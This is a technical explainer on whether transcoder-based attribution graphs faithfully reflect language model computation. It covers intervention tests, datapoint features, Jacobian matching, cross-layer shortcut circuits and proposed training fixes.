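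These interventions are also fairly coarse. The researchers typically changed several related features at once and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. They tried different ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so they set them to negative multiples of their original values. In the graph for the "DAG" acronym, reversing the activation of the single feature for saying an A in second place had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect. This suggests that the feature is part of the mechanism but that the intervention missed other parts. Large interventions can succeed even if the local replacement model predicts the size of their effects poorly, which may partly explain the contrast with the side-by-side comparison.

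Ameisen and colleagues also ran two less selective tests, each on 20 prompts. In the first, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the original model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the output through all paths in the graph predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the logit, then its activation strength. Multi-step paths therefore contain information about the original model that direct edges lack.

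In the second test, the researchers took pairs of features and compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one, again through all paths, with the change in the later feature's activation when they removed the earlier one. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph orders the effects correctly and 0 that it has no predictive value. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph and no measurable effect, or the reverse.

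The 0.72 is easier to reach than it may appear, because it compares only the order of the effects and ignores their size and sign. Each intervention also covered the feature's own layer and the next two. A target that reads the residual stream within that range or immediately after it can respond only through direct effects, so some of the agreement is nearly automatic. The result still supports using influence to decide which nodes deserve attention, which is its main role in pruning.

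*DifFRACT* ran a similar test with PLTs in an image generator. For each of its 86 graphs, it took the 30 most influential features, removed each one at its own position in the original model and measured the change in the preactivations of the other 29. The rest of the model ran unmodified, so attention patterns and denominators could change. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for image features and 0.55 for text features. The models and procedures differ too much for a direct comparison with the earlier 0.72, though these correlations are not much lower even with attention free to change. The targets came from the paper's own case studies, not a random sample.

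Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The predictions were most accurate for the few pairs with the strongest influence. Among pairs with low or medium influence, two with about the same predicted effect could differ tenfold or more in actual effect.

Independent evidence on language models is scarce. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found no standalone audit of the faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs comparable to those for sparse autoencoders. So the most detailed figures for a language model still come from the group that developed the method, and they are for an 18-layer research model that others cannot run.

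## Whether the transcoder computes as the MLPs do

Freezing and error terms make a local replacement model match the original on one prompt, but they don't change which features the transcoder learned or which inputs those features depend on. An attribution graph therefore also depends on the assumption that when the features produce the right MLP output, they do so from the same inputs and through the same intermediate steps as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the extent to which this is true. They point out that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the original MLPs, with errors that appear only on unusual inputs.

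### Right outputs from the wrong inputs

An error term measures the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, but not how either output was computed. Suppose an MLP responds only to the first coordinate of the residual stream, and the second coordinate always equals the first in the training text. A transcoder feature that reads the second coordinate then predicts the MLP's output perfectly. Every error term is zero, but the graph attributes the output to whatever wrote the second coordinate. If a researcher changed only the first coordinate, the MLP would respond and the feature would not.

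Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this problem because they describe only what a vector contains. The description is valid if the features are understandable and add up to the vector. A transcoder describes a computation, and different computations can give the same output, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) admits underestimating how large a change this was when researchers adopted transcoders in 2024.

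Transcoders are hard to check against an ordinary language model because nobody knows the right set of features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore trained a five-layer model on children's stories, making its MLPs sparse from the start. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active write to the residual stream at each token, so every MLP output is exactly a sum of 8 known vectors. Most of these neurons are easy to interpret.

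They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer, with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, so it could have copied the MLP exactly. Its reconstruction error was only 1%, but when they matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar decoder vector, the cosine similarity averaged 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. The average may combine many close matches with some neurons that the transcoder missed altogether. Either way, the transcoder's set of features differed noticeably from the MLP's neurons despite the low error. An SAE trained on the same outputs did worse, with 3.8% error and a similarity of 0.465, so training to predict the output from the input does seem to bring features closer to the MLP's neurons.

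### A feature for one repeated data point

Olah shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original lacks. In this toy example, the original model replaces each coordinate of its input with its absolute value:

```
y_i  =  ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)
```

Each coordinate has two neurons of its own and doesn't affect the others. In the training data, each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh sparsity penalty learns the original neurons almost exactly.

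Olah then repeated one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature, which contributes

```
p · ReLU( s · (p · x) − b )
```

to the output, where s and b are learned numbers. With s = 1 and b = 2, for example, p · x is 3 when the input is p, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes exactly p, the correct output. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates changed too, so that they no longer responded to p.

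The sparsity penalty explains why. It roughly counts active features, and on p the original solution needs three of them while the datapoint feature does the job alone. The average saving over the training data is therefore about

```
2  ×  (penalty per active feature)  ×  (share of the data that is p)
```

The saving disappears if p never repeats or if there is no sparsity penalty. Olah varied how often p repeats and the strength of the penalty, and found that the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed.

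The datapoint feature is wrong here because the original model treats p like any other input. If x_1 rises from 1 to 1.1, the original raises only y_1, by 0.1, whereas the datapoint feature raises y_1, y_2 and y_3 by 0.1 each. A graph for p would have no error nodes but would wrongly show each output depending on all three inputs. A datapoint feature would be correct if the original had memorized p, as language models do with some passages. Real transcoders also train with a sparsity penalty on text that contains repeated passages, such as license terms, though Olah doesn't measure how often they learn datapoint features.

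### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The two solutions produce the same output on p but have different slopes there. A Jacobian is the matrix of all these slopes, with the effect of input j on output i in row i and column j. For the first three coordinates at p, the Jacobians are

```
original model        datapoint feature
   1  0  0                1  1  1
   0  1  0                1  1  1
   0  0  1                1  1  1
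```

Olah proposes adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

```
‖ J_MLP − J_transcoder ‖²
```

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries, which is 6 in the example. For a layer of ReLU neurons, the Jacobian is the sum of one matrix per active neuron, the outer product of its output and input weights. It therefore depends on what the neurons read and write, but not on irrelevant differences such as their order.

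Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive. With a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, each one has about 17 million entries, and there is one for every layer and token. The same quantity equals

```
K · average over random vectors v of  ‖ J_MLP v − J_transcoder v ‖²
```

where K is a constant. Software can compute the product of a Jacobian and a vector without computing the whole matrix. In the example, v = (1, −1, 0) gives (1, −1, 0) for the original and (0, 0, 0) for the datapoint feature, so a single random vector can already reveal the mismatch.

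With this term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly off. Training could still exploit the loss, for example by creating features with large weights and very negative biases. Such features add steep slopes but are barely active, so they incur little sparsity penalty. Olah found that the tanh penalty reduces this problem.

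A perfect match may not be desirable. If the original model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also take part in other concepts, its Jacobian should have one large component for the active concept and nine small ones for the others. A good transcoder would leave out the small components. Nobody knows how large they are in a real model, so it is unclear how close the match should be. Olah describes all these results as very preliminary.

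### How closely real transcoders match

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 openly available per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They compared the transcoders' Jacobians with the MLPs' by cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long vector. For a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3. Even with the best rescaling, that transcoder's Jacobian can account for only about 9% (0.3 squared) of the squared norm of the MLP's Jacobian. Olah's argument about superposition predicts a shortfall, but the similarity doesn't show how much of the remaining 91% or so a transcoder ought to capture.

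Nearly all the match came from neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both closely resemble those of a single MLP neuron. Neuron features alone reached about 0.3, and all other features together about 0.05. In late layers, neuron features made up more than half of all feature activations.

Neuron features were also more likely to reappear when training started from different random values. Of the roughly 256,000 features in one transcoder, about 20,400 had a close match in a second training run, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. In one of the two training setups, many other features stayed close to their random starting directions. Such features can help predict the output without corresponding to anything in the MLP.

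In another test, they kept only the most active neurons and corrected the MLP's output with a trained linear map. The resulting model reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than a model with transcoders, but its next-token predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on predictions, which is another reason not to judge transcoders by reconstruction error.

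These results don't show that all other features are artifacts. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons that each respond to several concepts are active, and the transcoder combines neurons into features that respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate real concepts. They measured slopes but did not test whether the transcoders respond correctly to interventions, which can be so large that slopes predict their effects poorly.

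### Two steps that become one

A CLT can also be wrong about the number of steps, because its features can write to later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, demonstrates this with a model that computes

```
(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)
```

The inputs are 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the model needs two MLPs:

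```
first MLP:     e = ReLU(a − b − 1)      f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
               g = ReLU(c − d − 1)      h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

second MLP:    i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The output i is therefore 1 only if both pairs differ. All nine values have separate dimensions in the residual stream, so the second MLP clearly reads e to h and not the original inputs.

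The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer served as a lookup table. Four recognized the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four recognized pairs with equal values. PLTs trained on the same model did use features in the second layer, which read e to h as the original does.

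A simplified version of the shortcut is easy to write down. The feature

```
ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)
```

is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Three similar features cover the other true cases, and together they can write i directly. The original computes e to h from the inputs and then i from e to h. The CLT computes e to h from the inputs and also i from the inputs, as two separate one-step circuits.

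Both versions give the right answer for all 16 inputs, so all the error terms are zero, but the versions respond differently to interventions. For (1, −1, 1, −1), removing e from the stream between the two MLPs lowers the original's i from 1 to 0, while the shortcut's i stays at 1. The versions can also differ on new inputs. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original gives e = 2 and i = 1, while the simplified shortcut gives i = 0.

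A one-step explanation that always predicts the right output on realistic inputs is often good enough for finding out which input tokens matter. But researchers also use attribution graphs to find out whether a model works out an intermediate result or recalls a memorized answer, and a CLT that removes intermediate steps can make multi-step computation look like recall.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

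The reduced penalty that lets a CLT merge repeated features also favors skipping a step in the computation. Once a first-layer feature is strongly active, using it to write the second layer's output as well adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas a new second-layer feature would add a full penalty.

TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize additional decoder vectors. In both cases, the training loss rewards accurate outputs and few active features but has no term for using the right intermediate steps.

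The size of the dictionary limits how many shortcuts a transcoder can learn. To check whether n pairs all differ, the original circuit would need 2n + 1 neurons, but the shortcut would need a separate feature for each of the 2ⁿ true cases. That is 4 features for two pairs and about a million for twenty. A CLT could still learn shortcuts for combinations that are common in its training data. Shortcuts are therefore probably most likely in memorized passages and frequent phrases, much as repetition led to the datapoint feature in Olah's toy model.

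### Comparing CLTs and PLTs in language models

The researchers behind the Boolean example then looked for signs of the same effect in a real model by training a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 Small with otherwise similar settings. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. This fits the idea that early CLT features take over work from later ones. However, Zhuo and colleagues found that the middle layers of their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base were among those with the most active features.

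In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all positive contributions to the top output came from features in the first two layers of the CLT. With PLTs, they were spread fairly evenly over all layers. However, a faithful CLT would also shift contributions toward early layers, because it replaces a chain of repeated features with the first one.

A more specific disagreement between the PLT and CLT graphs appeared when Gemma 2 2B added "sell" to the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software license. In the PLT graph, one group of late features promoted forms of "sell", and another responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them. This suggested that the model combined general grammar with some memorized information about the license. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its output features connected mainly to features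 in the first two layers that identified tokens or were active almost everywhere, which suggested that the model had simply memorized the text.

The verb-list features also activate on text other than the license. They were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect on an invented license. The features therefore correspond to something that affects the original model's output but is absent from the CLT graph.

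This doesn't show that the PLT explanation is right in every respect, because the true mechanism is unknown. The PLTs and the CLT also came from different groups, so some of the difference may be due to their size or training. The paper describes its evidence from real language models as preliminary.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found another warning sign in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They suggest that the connections to later layers may not be faithful. But the correlation alone can't show whether they are, because a feature that correctly summarized neurons in several layers would not closely resemble any one of them.

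### Copenhagen, Denmark and back again

Anthropic's own example is the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", on which the CLT merges a chain of Copenhagen features into features in layer 1. In the PLT graph, Ameisen and colleagues describe Copenhagen features that not only repeat across layers but also activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another in later layers.

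The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. They call this unfaithful to the extent that the exchange also happens in the original model, and the PLT graph alone can't establish that it does. Merging the later layers would lose little if they only amplified "Copenhagen", but the CLT would omit a real interaction if those layers used information about Denmark to strengthen "Copenhagen".

To help distinguish the two cases, a researcher could remove the Denmark direction from the residual stream between two layers and check whether the later MLPs' outputs still represent Copenhagen as strongly. If they did, the Denmark step would be unnecessary for that part of the computation. If they represented it less strongly, the CLT would have merged two steps that depend on each other. A researcher who saw only the CLT graph would have no reason to try this experiment, since the graph doesn't show the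 exchange.

### What limits the divergence

The main defence of transcoders is that they must match the output of every MLP, not just the model's final answer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. A transcoder has only one layer of features to predict each MLP output, which rules out many alternative mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues also hope that training on varied text makes it harder for a transcoder to rely on coincidences.

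This argument is stronger for PLTs than for CLTs. A PLT has to predict each MLP's output from that MLP's own input, while a CLT can also use the inputs of any earlier MLPs. In the sorting comparison, a CLT has to reproduce the memory contents after every step but can calculate each from the original list. The Boolean CLT does this, matching both MLP outputs perfectly while omitting the connection between them.

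In the case studies, interventions in the original model mostly had the predicted effects, which is some evidence that real CLTs often capture the mechanisms researchers care about. These tests are coarse, however. They can confirm that a feature for Texas matters for the answer "Austin", for example, but could easily fail to reveal that the CLT skipped a step between the two.

The shorter paths of a CLT graph are also easier to read, but readability is separate from faithfulness. Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity, which is whether a transcoder describes a mechanism in the cleanest way, and considers faithfulness the more serious concern. A needlessly complicated graph takes longer to read, but a simple graph of the wrong mechanism can mislead. When a claim depends on intermediate steps, it is sensible to compare the CLT graph with a PLT graph and use interventions to decide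 between them where they disagree.

### Training for faithfulness

One proposal for reducing shortcuts is to have the CLT penalty add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the combined vector, which would increase the penalty for writing to many layers. But if the sum stays inside the tanh, the change should have little effect on strong features. For a feature with an activation of 1 that writes vectors of length 1 to two layers, the length would be 2 instead of 1.41, and with c = 4 the tanh value is practically 1 in both cases. In an informal trial on Qwen-3, the distribution of active features over the layers changed little. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder separately would stop the penalty from favoring features that write to many layers, but it would also remove much of the incentive to merge genuine repetition.

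Another proposal would limit each feature to writing to its own layer and the next four. A CLT for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base would then need 170 decoder matrices instead of 666. Training would take less compute, and features could no longer skip most of the model, though they could still skip steps within those five layers.

Jacobian matching might also help with skipped steps, although Olah tested it only on a single layer. In the Boolean CLT, the prediction for the second MLP's output doesn't depend on that MLP's input, because no second-layer feature is active. The original MLP's output does depend on its input, so a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians would favor using second-layer features in the CLT.

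In 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski introduced neuron initialization, which starts each feature with the input direction of a randomly chosen MLP neuron, plus a little noise, instead of a random direction. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, 92% of features then had an encoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, up from 11%. Training also reached the same loss sooner and left fewer dead features.

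These numbers are less conclusive than they look because many features stay close to where they start, so an encoder that begins as a copy of a neuron will often still resemble one at the end. The rise in decoder similarity, from 12% to 93% of features, is better evidence because all the decoders started at zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the new transcoders predict the effects of interventions more accurately.

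The sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues could provide a stricter test for such methods. Its neurons are known, so researchers can measure directly whether a change in training recovers more of them. If a method cannot recover them, there is little reason to trust the features it finds in a larger model. A method that does recover them may still fail on a large model, because the sparse model has only five layers and writes simple stories.
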